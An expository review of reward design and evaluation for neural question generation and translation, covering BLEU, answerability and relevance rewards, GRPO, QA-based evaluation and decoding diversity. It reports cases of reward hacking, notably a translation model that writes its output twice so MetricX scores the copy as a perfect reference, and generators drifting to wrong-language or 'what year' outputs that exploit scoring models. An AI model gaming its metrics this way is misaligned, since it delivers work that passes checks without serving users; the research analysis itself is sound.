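The answerability reward used a QA model's confidence. If pₛ and pₑ are the highest probabilities that the model gives to the start and end of a permissible answer span, the reward is essentially

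−log(1 − √(pₛpₑ))

This formula doesn't include the intended answer, so any confident answer could earn a high reward. Xie and colleagues subtracted a fixed baseline of log 2 instead of the greedy question's reward. Training therefore reinforced any question for which the quantity under the square root gave a confidence above 50%.

They had people rate questions on 200 passages from five of the generators, with three workers for each question.

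| Reward | BLEU-4 | Fluency (1–5) | Relevance (1–3) | Answerability (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.46 | 3.98 | 2.77 | 0.67 |
| Fluency | 15.22 | 4.07 | 2.78 | 0.61 |
| Relevance | 14.83 | 4.24 | 2.83 | 0.70 |
| Answerability | 13.95 | 3.82 | 2.63 | 0.46 |
| All three | 15.41 | 4.10 | 2.72 | 0.53 |

The relevance reward improved all three human ratings and cut the share of unreadable questions from 11.8% to 4.4%. The answerability reward lowered all three ratings, answerability most of all. With 200 passages, the rise from 0.67 to 0.70 could easily be chance, but the fall to 0.46 is too large to be chance.

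BLEU rose with every reward and was highest for the generator trained on all three, even though people could answer that generator's questions less often than the original generator's. BLEU rose partly because the questions got shorter. The original generator's questions were on average 1.44 times as long as the human ones, and reinforcement learning reduced this ratio to between 1.13 and 1.25, which removed unmatched words without necessarily improving the questions.

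After the generator was trained on the answerability reward, 45.0% of its questions were "what year" questions, up from 11.2%. HotpotQA contains many questions about dates, and Xie and colleagues think the QA model had learned to be confident on any such question. The generator trained on all three rewards produced "The Worst Journey in The Worst Journey was born in what year?" about a book published in 1922, and this nonsensical question received a high answerability reward. A sensible question about which organisation publishes a certain magazine received a low one, apparently because answering it required combining two facts.

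According to Xie and colleagues, a reward tends to improve questions when it tracks human judgement. The typical relevance reward rose with each step in the human rating, but the median answerability reward was low whether or not people could answer the question. Xie and colleagues recommend measuring how well a reward agrees with human ratings before training, instead of checking BLEU afterwards.

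The explanation fits their results, though three rewards are a small sample. Hosking and Riedel's correlation of 0.439 also shows that moderate agreement is not enough. The models' training data may matter too. The relevance classifier was trained on thousands of bad questions, including ones with a single wrong name. The QA model answered HotpotQA's own questions well, with an F1 of 83.44, but did not assess faulty ones well. It was trained on HotpotQA, where every question has an answer, so it had not learned to recognise a question without one.

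### Does the pattern hold with newer models?

Many researchers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead of plain REINFORCE. The model writes several outputs for the same prompt, and the program compares each reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive Aᵢ more likely and the others less likely. The group mean replaces the greedy question's reward. The loss often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which serves part of the same purpose as imitation in the mixed loss.

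Pfeifer, Banerjee and Usbeck (2026), in *Text-to-SPARQL Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to translate questions about computer-science publications into SPARQL, a database query language. This task allows a more direct reward than most, because a program can run the query and compare its results with the correct ones. Their main reward was based on this comparison, with smaller terms for format, length and use of the right database items. In one run, they also rewarded the model for its BLEU score against the reference query and for matching that query's length.

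With the added terms, the share of queries that ran without an error rose from 0.83 to 0.85, but the share with exactly the right answer fell from 0.47 to 0.44. For kinds of query absent from the training data, the share with exactly the right answer fell from 0.53 to 0.48. Pfeifer and colleagues suggest that the similarity term favoured queries worded like the reference over others that were just as correct. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of this size could be due to chance, and the experiment did not separate the effect of BLEU from that of the length term.

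Reference queries can be useful examples to learn from even when they are a poor basis for a reward. A model trained simply to imitate them got 69% of the answers right overall, but only 40% on unfamiliar kinds of query.

The best evidence for BLEU comes from a different task. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained language models to follow general instructions, such as requests for a piece of writing, with BLEU against a reference response as the only reward. They compared BLEU with a reward model, a neural network trained on human preferences between responses. The figures below are averages over four benchmarks, on which another language model judged the responses.

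| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitation of the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU as reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Training with random rewards gave the larger Qwen model an average of only 35.3, so the BLEU reward contained real information. Two annotators compared 120 pairs of responses from the Qwen2.5-7B models. One rated the BLEU-trained model's response better or tied in 67.5% of the pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. Both annotators co-wrote the paper, but they did not know which model had written which response.

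This result is compatible with Xie and colleagues' explanation, because BLEU matched human judgments much better here than it does on questions. Chang and colleagues measured this on 889 prompts for which users had chosen between two responses. With five references from strong language models, the response with the higher BLEU was the users' choice 74.2% of the time. The figure was 76.7% for the reward model that Chang and colleagues later used for training, and 65.1% for always choosing the longer response. With a single reference from a very small model, BLEU's figure was 60.9%.

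BLEU also has more text to compare in a long response than in a question of a dozen words. One prompt asked for the world population in 2000, with the answer in two languages. The matching text included the language headings and the figure 6.1, so the overlap reflected both format and factual accuracy. BLEU agreed poorly with people in mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look quite different. Chang and colleagues attribute their success to stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms, but they did not test these causes separately. Across references from different language models, the correlation between BLEU's agreement with people and the quality of the trained model was only 0.34.

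### Translation scores and their blind spots

Machine translation researchers have more human judgements to draw on, but their recent results suggest that better scores may not solve the problem. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter multilingual model to raise its score on MetricX, a neural metric that rates translations without a reference and agrees closely with human ratings. The language a translation is in has little effect on its MetricX score. After training on MetricX alone, the model produced 92.43% of its outputs in the wrong language, up from 7.67%.

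A much smaller model exploited MetricX in another way. MetricX can also accept a reference translation as input. The model learned to write its translation twice in every output, and MetricX treated the second copy as a reference that matched perfectly.

Liu and colleagues repaired the reward by giving the lowest possible score to text in the wrong language and adding a term for how well the words of the source and the translation match. The rate of wrong-language output fell to 4.44%. Human judges preferred the new model's English–Kannada translations to the original model's in 51% of cases and rated them equal in 39%. The figures for Azerbaijani–Portuguese were 42% and 34%. A reward with known faults can therefore be made useful, but the researchers had to see the faults in the output before they could fix them.

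A common safeguard is to train on one score and evaluate with another. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) show in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* that this can fail when the scores are related. They call the problem metric interference, which arises when the same score, or a similar one, is used to shape a system and then to evaluate it. They studied selecting training data and choosing the best of several candidate translations, both milder uses of a score than reinforcement learning.

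In one test, a model wrote 20 Chinese translations of each English text, and the program picked one using COMET, a neural score. COMET rose from 87.22 for the model's greedy translations to 88.38 for the selected ones, while BLEU fell from 44.46 to 40.21. Several other neural scores also rose, but they may not be independent confirmation, because developers train many of these scores on similar data and they can share the same errors.

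Human judgements support that suspicion. In a 2024 translation competition, a system that chose its outputs with COMET came first for all 11 language pairs in the automatic ranking, which used two other neural scores, but not in the human ranking. Koehn, Lakougna and colleagues (2025) warned that their preliminary automatic ranking for the 2025 competition might favour systems that use scores to choose among candidates. In the final results, reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), one system led the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human judges rated it considerably lower than their top systems.

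## Do higher scores yield better training data for question answering?

Human ratings measure whether a question looks good to people, but a student model may still learn little from it. Testing this requires training a student model, which Zhang and Bansal did using questions from the generators in their reward experiment.

### The generator as annotator

QA-based evaluation starts from the idea that a perfect generator could replace the people who write training questions. The procedure has four steps:

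1. Take passages without human questions, in which a program has already marked possible answers.
2. Have each generator write a question for every marked answer.
3. Train a QA model of the same design on each generator's questions.
4. Test the trained models on human-written SQuAD questions and compare their EM and F1.

Only the questions differ between the training sets, so a difference between the students should come from the questions, apart from chance.

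The passages and answers came from *Harvesting Paragraph-Level Question-Answer Pairs from Wikipedia* (Du and Cardie, 2018). Du and Cardie ran an answer extractor and a question generator over the 10,000 top-ranked Wikipedia articles to produce about 1.26 million question-answer pairs. Zhang and Bansal kept the passages and answers but used their own generators to produce new questions, keeping the original questions only for comparison.

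Du and Cardie had already tried a simpler form of the test. They trained a QA model, DocReader, on their generated questions, and it answered 81.65% of the held-out generated questions exactly right. On SQuAD's human-written questions it scored about 45.2%, while the same model trained on SQuAD scored 69.5%. A QA model can evidently do well on one generator's questions without doing well on people's, so the test's final step has to use questions that people wrote.

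Zhang and Bansal split SQuAD's official development set in half. They used one half to choose settings and the other, about 5,300 questions, for the final test. Their question-answering model was a version of BiDAF that uses word representations from the language model ELMo. BiDAF is a recurrent network that compares the passage and the question word by word. They trained the model on samples of 10%, 20% and 30% of the generated data, or roughly 120,000, 240,000 and 360,000 questions.

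### What the two rewards brought

The experiment compared three generators. The oldest was Du and Cardie's. The second, the baseline, was Zhang and Bansal's generator, also built on ELMo and trained by imitation. The third was that baseline after further training with REINFORCE, alternating three batches that used the QPP reward with one that used the QAP reward.

| Automatic score | Baseline | With both rewards |
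|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 17.00 | 18.37 |
| METEOR | 21.44 | 22.65 |
| ROUGE-L | 45.89 | 46.68 |
| Q-BLEU1 | 47.80 | 49.63 |
| QPP | 27.29 | 28.03 |
| QAP | 45.15 | 48.37 |

Zhang and Bansal raised BLEU-4 more by using QPP alone (to 18.25) or QAP alone (to 18.12) as the reward than by using BLEU-4 itself (to 17.72).

The human raters preferred the new generator by 160 votes to 131, with 9 ties, but this is weaker support than it may seem. If the raters had no real preference and voted independently, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten.

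The next table gives the students' results as EM / F1. In the last three rows, the student also trained on SQuAD's roughly 87,000 human-written questions, and each batch was half human-written and half generated.

| Training data | Oldest generator | Baseline | With both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 generated questions | 53.20 / 65.47 | 55.06 / 67.83 | 55.89 / 68.26 |
| 240,000 | 53.40 / 66.28 | 56.23 / 69.23 | 56.69 / 69.19 |
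| 360,000 | 53.12 / 65.57 | 57.14 / 69.39 | 57.05 / 70.17 |
| SQuAD + 120,000 | 71.16 / 80.75 | 71.94 / 81.26 | 72.20 / 81.44 |
| SQuAD + 240,000 | 72.02 / 81.00 | 72.03 / 81.38 | 72.22 / 81.81 |
| SQuAD + 360,000 | 71.48 / 81.02 | 72.61 / 81.46 | 72.69 / 82.22 |

With generated questions only, the rewards changed EM by +0.83, +0.46 and −0.09 points, an average gain of 0.40, and raised F1 by an average of 0.39. With SQuAD added, the average gains were 0.18 for EM and 0.46 for F1. The reward-trained generator scored higher than the baseline in ten of the twelve comparisons, but these comparisons are far from independent, since they all involve the same two generators and the same test questions.

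A student trained on SQuAD alone scored 71.92 EM and 81.26 F1. The students trained only on the baseline's questions averaged about 16 EM points lower, despite having more training questions. Using the rewards closed roughly a fortieth of that gap.

### How much is a point of BLEU worth?

The small gain in EM is notable because EM does not always rise so much less than BLEU-4. Going from the oldest generator to the baseline raised BLEU-4 from 15.16 to 17.00 and EM by an average of 2.90 points.

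| Change | BLEU-4 gain | Average EM gain | EM gain per BLEU point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest generator to baseline | 1.84 | 2.90 | 1.58 |
| Baseline to both rewards | 1.37 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

By this measure, a BLEU point gained through the rewards was worth less than a fifth of one gained by building a better generator.

BLEU scores are comparable only if they come from the same test questions, which is not always the case in this literature. One earlier system in Zhang and Bansal's results had swapped the usual development and test sets. When they evaluated their reward-trained generator with the same swap, its BLEU-4 was 20.76 instead of 18.37, a larger difference than the gain from the rewards. The three scores used here (15.16, 17.00 and 18.37) all come from the usual test set.

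Some of the oldest generator's questions were nearly useless. One passage says that Nigerian ethnic groups such as the Ogoni have suffered severe environmental degradation because of petroleum extraction, and the marked answer is "petroleum extraction". The oldest generator asked "what is the main reason for the ethnic groups?" Zhang and Bansal's ELMo generator asked "why has nigeria experienced severe environmental degradation?" This question is slightly too broad, but a question-answering model can still learn something from it.

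The contrast between the two rates also depends on how one measures the benefit. When the students were also trained on SQuAD, moving from the oldest generator to the baseline raised F1 by an average of 0.44 points, and adding the rewards raised it by 0.46. For EM, the average gains were 0.64 and 0.18 points. The rewards therefore compare poorly mainly when the student has no human-written questions, or when the measure is EM.

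### Could the gain be chance?

A different 5,300 test questions would have given slightly different results. Because both students answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out: an easy question helps both. What matters is the share d of questions that exactly one of the two students gets right. When the students are about equally accurate, the standard error of the difference in EM is approximately

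√(d / n)

where n is the number of test questions. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times the standard error.

Zhang and Bansal did not report d, but Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, offer a way to estimate it. They studied how often pairs of models agreed on SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset, and fitted this formula:

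agreement = 0.434 + 0.593 × (lower accuracy) − 1.285 × (difference in accuracy)

For accuracies of 55.06% and 55.89%, the formula predicts 75% agreement, so d would be 25%. This estimate is doubtful because the formula comes from much more accurate models. Two students of the same design, trained on questions about the same answers, would probably agree more often. A reasonable optimistic guess for d is 10%.

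| Share that only one student gets right | Standard error | 95% margin | Difference detectable 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.43 points | ±0.85 | 1.22 |
| 25% | 0.69 points | ±1.35 | 1.92 |

The largest of the three EM gains without SQuAD, 0.83 points, amounts to about 44 questions. Suppose that the students disagreed on 530 questions, or 10%. The new student would then have won 287 of them and the old one 243. McNemar's test, the standard test for such paired results, divides the square of the difference by the total:

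(287 − 243)² / 530 = 3.65

The threshold for significance at the 5% level is 3.84, so even this gain falls just short under the optimistic assumption. Averaging over the three data sizes helps less than averaging over independent test sets would, because the same test questions appear each time. By contrast, moving from the oldest generator to the baseline gained between 1.86 and 4.02 points, which is more than the margin even when d is 25%.

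The rewards may still have had an effect. With the optimistic margin, the first result is compatible with anything from no gain to a gain of about 1.7 points. The test was too small to tell. Even if the students disagreed on only 10% of the questions, detecting a true gain of 0.4 points with 80% probability would take about 49,000 questions, nine times as many as the test had. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the smallest detectable difference in advance, so that researchers can decide whether a test is worth running.

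Training adds a second kind of chance variation. The same student trained twice on the same data usually ends up slightly different, because its starting values and the order of its examples are random. Card and colleagues point out that comparing two training methods, as opposed to two finished models, has to account for this variation. Zhang and Bansal report no repeated runs for their QA-based evaluation. The variation could matter there, since EM rose from 71.16 to 72.02 and then fell to 71.48 as they added more of the oldest generator's questions to SQuAD.

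Repeating only the student training would not be enough either, because reinforcement learning can also give different results each time. A proper test would train several generators with the rewards and several without, then train several students on each generator's questions.

### Generators built on BERT

Zhang and Bansal repeated the experiment with a stronger generator that used the language model BERT instead of ELMo. This time they tested each reward separately as well as both together, but with only one amount of data, 120,000 questions.

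| Generator | BLEU-4 | QPP | QAP | Student's EM | Student's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.05 | 29.08 | 54.61 | 58.63 | 69.97 |
| With QPP reward | 18.51 | 30.14 | 55.67 | 60.49 | 71.81 |
| With QAP reward | 18.65 | 30.09 | 57.51 | 60.12 | 71.14 |
| With both rewards | 18.58 | 30.10 | 56.39 | 59.11 | 70.87 |

The gains from the single rewards are no longer negligible, at 1.86 EM points for QPP alone and 1.49 for QAP alone. Both exceed the 95% margin even if the students disagreed on a quarter of the questions, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain them. Variation between training runs could still explain them.

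The ratio of EM gain to BLEU gain also reverses. The QPP reward raised BLEU-4 by only 0.46, but EM rose by about four points per BLEU point. Going from the oldest generator to the BERT baseline raised BLEU-4 by 2.89 and EM by 3.52, or 1.2 points of EM per BLEU point. Evidently, a given BLEU gain does not improve the trained QA models by a fixed amount, and the unfavourable ratio in the ELMo experiment is not a general property of rewards.

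The automatic scores separated the baseline from the reward-trained generators, as the baseline scored lowest on BLEU-4, QPP and QAP and its student also performed worst. The scores were much less informative about the three reward-trained generators. BLEU-4 ranked the QAP generator first and the QPP generator last, but the QPP generator had the best student. The QPP score correctly ranked the QPP generator first, by 0.04. None of the three scores ranked the generator with both rewards last, although its student was the worst of the three. The score differences were too small to expect a correct ranking, yet the students differed by up to 1.38 EM points.

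The two experiments agree better than they first appear to. In the ELMo experiment, Zhang and Bansal trained students for the combination of both rewards but not for either reward alone, so a single reward might have done better there too. The combination raised EM by 0.83 points with ELMo and 120,000 questions, and by 0.48 points with BERT. The two combinations were not identical, however, because the BERT version trained on QAP for three of every four batches, while the ELMo version gave QPP the larger share.

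The results suggest that gains in the scores carry over to students, but weakly and unevenly. Every reward-trained generator did at least slightly better than its baseline on average, but the size of this improvement had little to do with the size of the gain in BLEU-4.

### QRelScore as a reward

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *QRelScore*, tried a reward that uses neither the reference question nor the intended answer. QRelScore measures how relevant a question is to its passage, and has two parts. One compares the words of the question with those of the passage, using BERT's internal representations and its attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model connects two words. The other measures how much easier the passage becomes for the language model GPT-2 to predict once it has read the question:

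(log P(passage | question) − log P(passage)) / |log P(passage)|

A negative result counts as zero. QRelScore is the harmonic mean of the two parts, so it is low if either part is low.

Wang and colleagues used the score to train a generator based on BART, with the same self-critical reinforcement learning that Zhang and Bansal had used. The generator produced up to eight questions for each answer in SQuAD's training set. The researchers removed very short and very long questions, and those that contained the answer, then sampled 90,000 of the rest and added them to SQuAD. They used this data to train DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Adding all 90,000 questions improved its EM by 4.36% and its F1 by 3.13%.

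Those gains are much larger than Zhang and Bansal's, but they measure something different because they compare a student that had extra questions with one that had none. Wang and colleagues do not describe a student trained on questions from the same generator without the reward, so the gain could come largely from having more data. In *Generating Diverse and Consistent QA pairs from Contexts* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2020), a generator trained without reinforcement learning wrote ten question-answer pairs for each SQuAD passage, and adding them raised a BERT student's EM by 1.84 points.

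The only direct evidence about the reward comes from a comparison of QRelScore with BARTScore, which rates a question by the probability a language model assigns it given the passage. Student models did better with questions from the generator rewarded with QRelScore than from the one rewarded with BARTScore, whether they had all of SQuAD or a quarter of it. This suggests that the choice of reward matters, but it doesn't show that either reward is better than none.

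It is also unclear how well QRelScore reflects people's judgements. On SQuAD questions, Wang and colleagues found that its correlation with ratings of answerability was 0.511, compared with 0.473 for BARTScore. Mohammadshahi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.332 on their own sample of SQuAD questions, about the same as ROUGE-L's 0.345. On two other datasets, they found correlations of 0.415 and 0.351 for QRelScore. In *QGEval*, whose questions nearly all had high ratings, the correlation was −0.026.

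*QGEval* also found a correlation of −0.553 between QRelScore and conciseness, meaning that wordy questions tended to score higher. This is probably because of QRelScore's formula, since a long question that repeats much of the passage makes the passage easier to predict. BARTScore had the same weakness, with a correlation of −0.511 when it scored questions against the passage.

If QRelScore did improve the training data, that would be evidence that a reward can be useful without tracking human ratings. A wordy question that repeats the passage might annoy a reader and still be a good training example for a student model. But the experiment can't show whether QRelScore improved the data, because it has no student trained on the unrewarded generator's questions for comparison.

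### Other things that move the result

Du and Cardie's questions have served as training data for three QA models. DocReader reached about 45.2 EM on SQuAD after training on their full training set. With only a tenth of the questions, BiDAF reached 53.20 and BERT 55.11. (DocReader's figure is for the whole SQuAD development set and the others are for half of it, but that can explain only a small part of the gap.) Changing the QA model thus changed EM by about ten points with the same generator, far more than any reward did. EM figures from different papers are therefore weak evidence about which generator is better unless the papers trained the same QA model.

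Generated data also helps a stronger student less. After Zhang and Bansal filtered out questions with a low QAP, their best test-set results beat training on SQuAD alone by 1.69 EM points for BiDAF and 1.19 for BERT. We can't tell how much of either gain came from the rewards, because they didn't train a comparable student on the baseline generator's questions.

More generated questions help at first. Increasing the number of questions from the baseline from 120,000 to 360,000 raised EM by 2.08 points, about five times the average gain from the rewards. When the student also had SQuAD and the filter had removed the worst questions, the benefit soon levelled off. On the half of the data that Zhang and Bansal used for development, SQuAD alone gave an EM of 72.52. Adding generated questions raised EM to 73.96 with 142,000 examples in total and 74.42 with 424,000, but with 930,000 it was 74.27.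 Zhang and Bansal suspect that question quality sets an upper limit and that further progress would need more varied and trickier questions.

The test was favourable to generated data because SQuAD's articles, like the passages used for generation, came from Wikipedia's 10,000 top-ranked pages. Lee and colleagues also ran QA-based evaluation on Natural Questions, which contains real search-engine queries, and TriviaQA, which contains questions from trivia enthusiasts. They compared a generator like Zhang and Bansal's BERT baseline with the reward-trained one, using BERT as the student.

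| Test questions | Without rewards (EM / F1) | With rewards (EM / F1) |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 56.08 / 67.50 | 60.49 / 71.81 |
| Natural Questions | 30.98 / 44.96 | 30.59 / 45.29 |
| TriviaQA | 24.58 / 34.32 | 27.54 / 38.25 |

The rewards seem to have helped with trivia questions but made hardly any difference for search queries. The SQuAD row exaggerates their effect. Its reward-trained figures are identical to those Zhang and Bansal reported for the QPP reward, but their baseline scored 58.63 EM, while the baseline in this row scored 56.08. These two versions of nearly the same baseline differ by 2.55 points, more than the 1.86 points that the QPP reward added in the original experiment.

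To generate questions about new passages, a system must first choose the answers. Du and Cardie tested their answer extractor on SQuAD, where only 34% of the answers it chose exactly matched one that a crowdworker had picked, and about 52% overlapped with one. Many of the rest may be reasonable, since the crowdworkers wrote only a few questions for each passage. Others begin or end in the wrong place, and a question-answering model trained on them may make the same errors.

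Lee and colleagues built a generator that chooses the answer as well as writing the question. It uses random numbers to produce several different question-answer pairs from one passage. They added the parts one at a time and trained a new student after each step. Varying the questions raised EM on SQuAD from 56.08 to 58.66. Varying the answers as well raised it by another 10.8 points to 69.46, almost six times the gain from the best reward in Zhang and Bansal's experiments. Adding a training objective that tied each question more closely to its answer raised it to 71.18. A student trained on just 12,000 pairs from the finished system reached 61.38 EM, more than students trained on ten times as many questions from the reward-trained generator.

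Scores such as BLEU-4 and QPP cannot measure this kind of improvement. Researchers calculate them by giving the generator answers that people chose, because only those answers have reference questions. When the generator produces training data from new passages, it has to use answers that a program picks. This difference in inputs may explain part of the mismatch between the scores and the students' performance.

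## Why can a lower-scoring generator produce better training data?

When each answer has only one reference question, the safest way to raise a similarity score is to always use the most common wording. Suppose 60% of people would ask about a certain answer in wording A and 40% in wording B, and the score is 1 if the generated question matches the reference and 0 otherwise. A generator that always writes A averages 0.6. One that writes A and B as often as people do averages 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so it scores lower even though it imitates people perfectly. But a student model trained only on A gets no examples of the wording used in 40% of the questions it will be given.

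Questions can also differ in the facts they use. *On the Importance of Diversity in Question Generation for QA* (Sultan, Chandel and colleagues, 2020) shows four questions that one generator wrote for the answer "Tesla". According to the passage, *Time* magazine put Tesla on its cover for his 75th birthday in 1931, and more than 70 scientists and engineers sent congratulations. One question asks who appeared on the cover on his 75th birthday, and another asks which "mad scientist" received the congratulations, a description that is not in the passage. Each question gives a student model a different clue to the same answer, but at most one can closely match the reference question.

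### Beam search and nucleus sampling

A generator computes a probability for every possible next word, and a decoding method turns these probabilities into a question. Beam search looks for the question with the highest overall probability. With a beam size of 2, it keeps the two most probable beginnings, extends each with every possible next word, and again keeps the two most probable results. Suppose the first word is "who" with probability 0.48 or "which" with probability 0.24. If "appeared" follows "who" with probability 0.3, and "scientist" follows "which" with probability 0.7, then "which scientist" (0.168) overtakes "who appeared" (0.144). Beam search makes no random choices, so the same passage and answer always produce the same question.

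*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from a shortlist called the nucleus. The nucleus is the smallest set of most probable words whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value p. The program discards all other words and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The table shows the effect on an invented distribution for the first word of a question.

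| Next word | Generator's probability | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| who | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| which | 0.24 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| what | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| in | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| all other words | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method has a cut-off because of the words grouped in the last row. There are tens of thousands of them, and most are unsuitable. If each word in a twelve-word question had a 4% chance of coming from this group, 39% of questions would contain at least one such word.

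Holtzman and colleagues found that the most probable continuation of a story or article tends to be bland or repetitive, and much more predictable than what people write. They thought this mattered less for tasks such as translation, where the input leaves little freedom. Researchers had mostly used beam search, which looks for high-probability text, to generate questions. Sultan and colleagues suspected that question generation was more open-ended than translation.

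### Eight generators, five decoding settings

To test this, Sultan and colleagues trained eight question generators, using two sizes of the language model RoBERTa (125 million and 355 million parameters) and 5%, 20%, 50% or all of about 76,000 SQuAD questions. Each generator wrote one question for every human-chosen answer in another part of SQuAD, first with beam search (beam size 5) and then with nucleus sampling at four values of p. The researchers trained a BERT student on each set of questions, tested it on about 12,000 human-written ones, and averaged the results over five random seeds. BLEU-1 is the version of BLEU that counts only single words.

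| Generator | BLEU-1, beam search | BLEU-1, p = 0.95 | Student's F1, beam search | Student's F1, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 5% of data | 33.9 | 26.5 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| Small, 20% | 37.2 | 30.0 | 82.1 | 83.9 |
| Small, 50% | 39.1 | 31.4 | 82.8 | 84.8 |
| Small, all | 40.3 | 32.5 | 83.6 | 85.3 |
| Large, 5% | 35.9 | 28.7 | 83.2 | 83.1 |
| Large, 20% | 38.7 | 31.6 | 83.9 | 85.3 |
| Large, 50% | 40.6 | 33.6 | 84.3 | 85.7 |
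| Large, all | 41.6 | 34.4 | 84.5 | 86.1 |

With the same decoding method, better generators score higher on both BLEU-1 and F1. At p = 0.95, the eight generators rank in the same order on both measures, apart from one tie in F1. Changing the decoding method for a given generator moves the two measures in opposite directions. For all six generators trained on at least 20% of the data, the five decoding settings rank in exactly the reverse order by BLEU-1 as by F1.

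BLEU can therefore be a fair guide to which generator is better when both decode the same way, but still mislead when they decode differently. The small generator trained on 20% of the data scored 30.0 on BLEU-1 with nucleus sampling, while the small generator trained on all the data scored 40.3 with beam search. Yet the student trained on the first generator's data had the higher F1, 83.9 against 83.6.

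The advantage of nucleus sampling nearly disappeared for generators trained on only 5% of the data. Sampling at 0.95 raised F1 by 0.5 points for the small generator and lowered it by 0.1 for the large one. This is probably because a poorly trained generator assigns too much probability to wrong words, so sampling from a wider set of words introduces more errors.

For the large generator trained on all the data, the 1.6-point gain is probably not due to the particular test questions used. For exact match, the 95% margin on 12,000 questions would be about ±0.6 points if the two students disagreed on 10% of them, and ±0.9 if they disagreed on 25%. About a quarter of the gain came from dropping beam search, and the rest from letting the generator choose among more words. At p = 0.1, the nucleus almost always contained a single word, so the generator was in effect picking the most probable word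 each time, and F1 was already 84.9.

A student trained on the human-written questions for the same answers reached 86.3, only slightly more than the 86.1 from nucleus sampling. Using five questions per answer instead of one raised the result to 86.4. The single-question result shows that variety across passages helps even when the student sees only one question about each answer.

Sultan and colleagues also applied four of the generators, without further training, to news articles from the NewsQA dataset. With the large generator trained on all of the SQuAD data, nucleus sampling raised the student's F1 from 60.6 to 63.8. With the one trained on 20% of the data, F1 rose only from 60.4 to 60.6. A student trained on human questions reached 67.9.

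Other researchers have found smaller benefits. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), the decoding method made little difference to the student models. Nucleus sampling at 0.75 did best, but the researchers chose beam search because it was about twice as efficient and nearly as good. *Consecutive Question Generation via Dynamic Multitask Learning* (2022) reports that switching from beam search to nucleus sampling raised the result on SQuAD only from 85.51 to 85.59. Nucleus sampling seems to lower BLEU more reliably than it improves student models. In *A Well-Composed Text is Half Done!* (2022), it lowered question generators' BLEU scores by an average of 10.40 points, when the best score with ordinary decoding was about 21.

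### Asking about more of the passage

In Sultan and colleagues' SQuAD experiment, people had already chosen the answers. A generator that chooses its own answers can also repeat itself by returning to the same part of the passage. *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems* (2020) reports that beam search produced many repeated question-answer pairs, so its generator sampled from the 20 most probable words instead.

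To get more varied question-answer pairs, Yadav, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit over Implict*, trained the language model BART to write a pair about a given fifth of the passage, with a given question word, or about a given name or other entity. They compared these instructions with ordinary decoding methods by training a BERT student on 10,570 pairs from each. In the table, overlap is the average share of words that two pairs from the same passage have in common. Coverage is the share of the passage's five parts that contain at least one answer from five generated pairs.

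| Method | Overlap | Coverage | Student's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 63.1% | 36.8% | 76.66 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 57.4% | 57.2% | 77.15 |
| Diverse beam search | 46.9% | 49.8% | 77.37 |
| Question word given | 30.7% | 60.4% | 79.60 |
| Part of passage given | 36.1% | 77.6% | 81.49 |
| Entity given | 34.6% | 75.9% | 81.80 |

Nucleus sampling helped very little, and its student scored slightly lower on exact match than the student from greedy decoding. The instructions helped much more. Giving the question word produced the least overlap but the smallest gain of the three instructions. The two methods that covered most of the passage had the best students. This suggests that varying what the questions ask about matters more than varying their wording, though six methods are too few to establish it.

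For one passage about sea creatures called ctenophores, the generator without instructions produced five questions about what their tentacles consist of or are called. With instructions, it produced questions on other subjects but also made mistakes. For example, it paired the question "How long do the tentacles of cydippid ctenophores last?" with the answer "40 to 60 milliseconds", which is actually the time one species takes to flick out the side branches of its tentacles.

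The instructions helped a stronger generator less. With the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, Yadav and colleagues got an F1 of 83.53 from nucleus sampling and between 84.21 and 84.46 from the three instructions. A single prompt asking for both different question types and different parts of the passage gave 84.76, close to the 85.19 from human-written data. Results were erratic when training data was scarce. On five collections of customer reviews with about 100 training questions each, the instructions usually helped, but giving the question word led to an exact-match score of zero on grocery reviews, as did nucleus sampling on restaurant reviews.

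### How many errors can a student tolerate?

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2020), in *Improving the Robustness of QA Models to Challenge Sets*, built a generator that uses random numbers to vary both its answers and its questions. Its output was much more varied than that of Zhang and Bansal's reward-trained generator, but human raters judged it much worse. They found 27.8% of the questions from its most varied setting impossible to understand, compared with 2.9% for the reward-trained generator, and 42.9% of the answers fully correct, compared with 75.4%. The varied generator also recovered less of the reference questions' wording, even with 50 attempts at each question.

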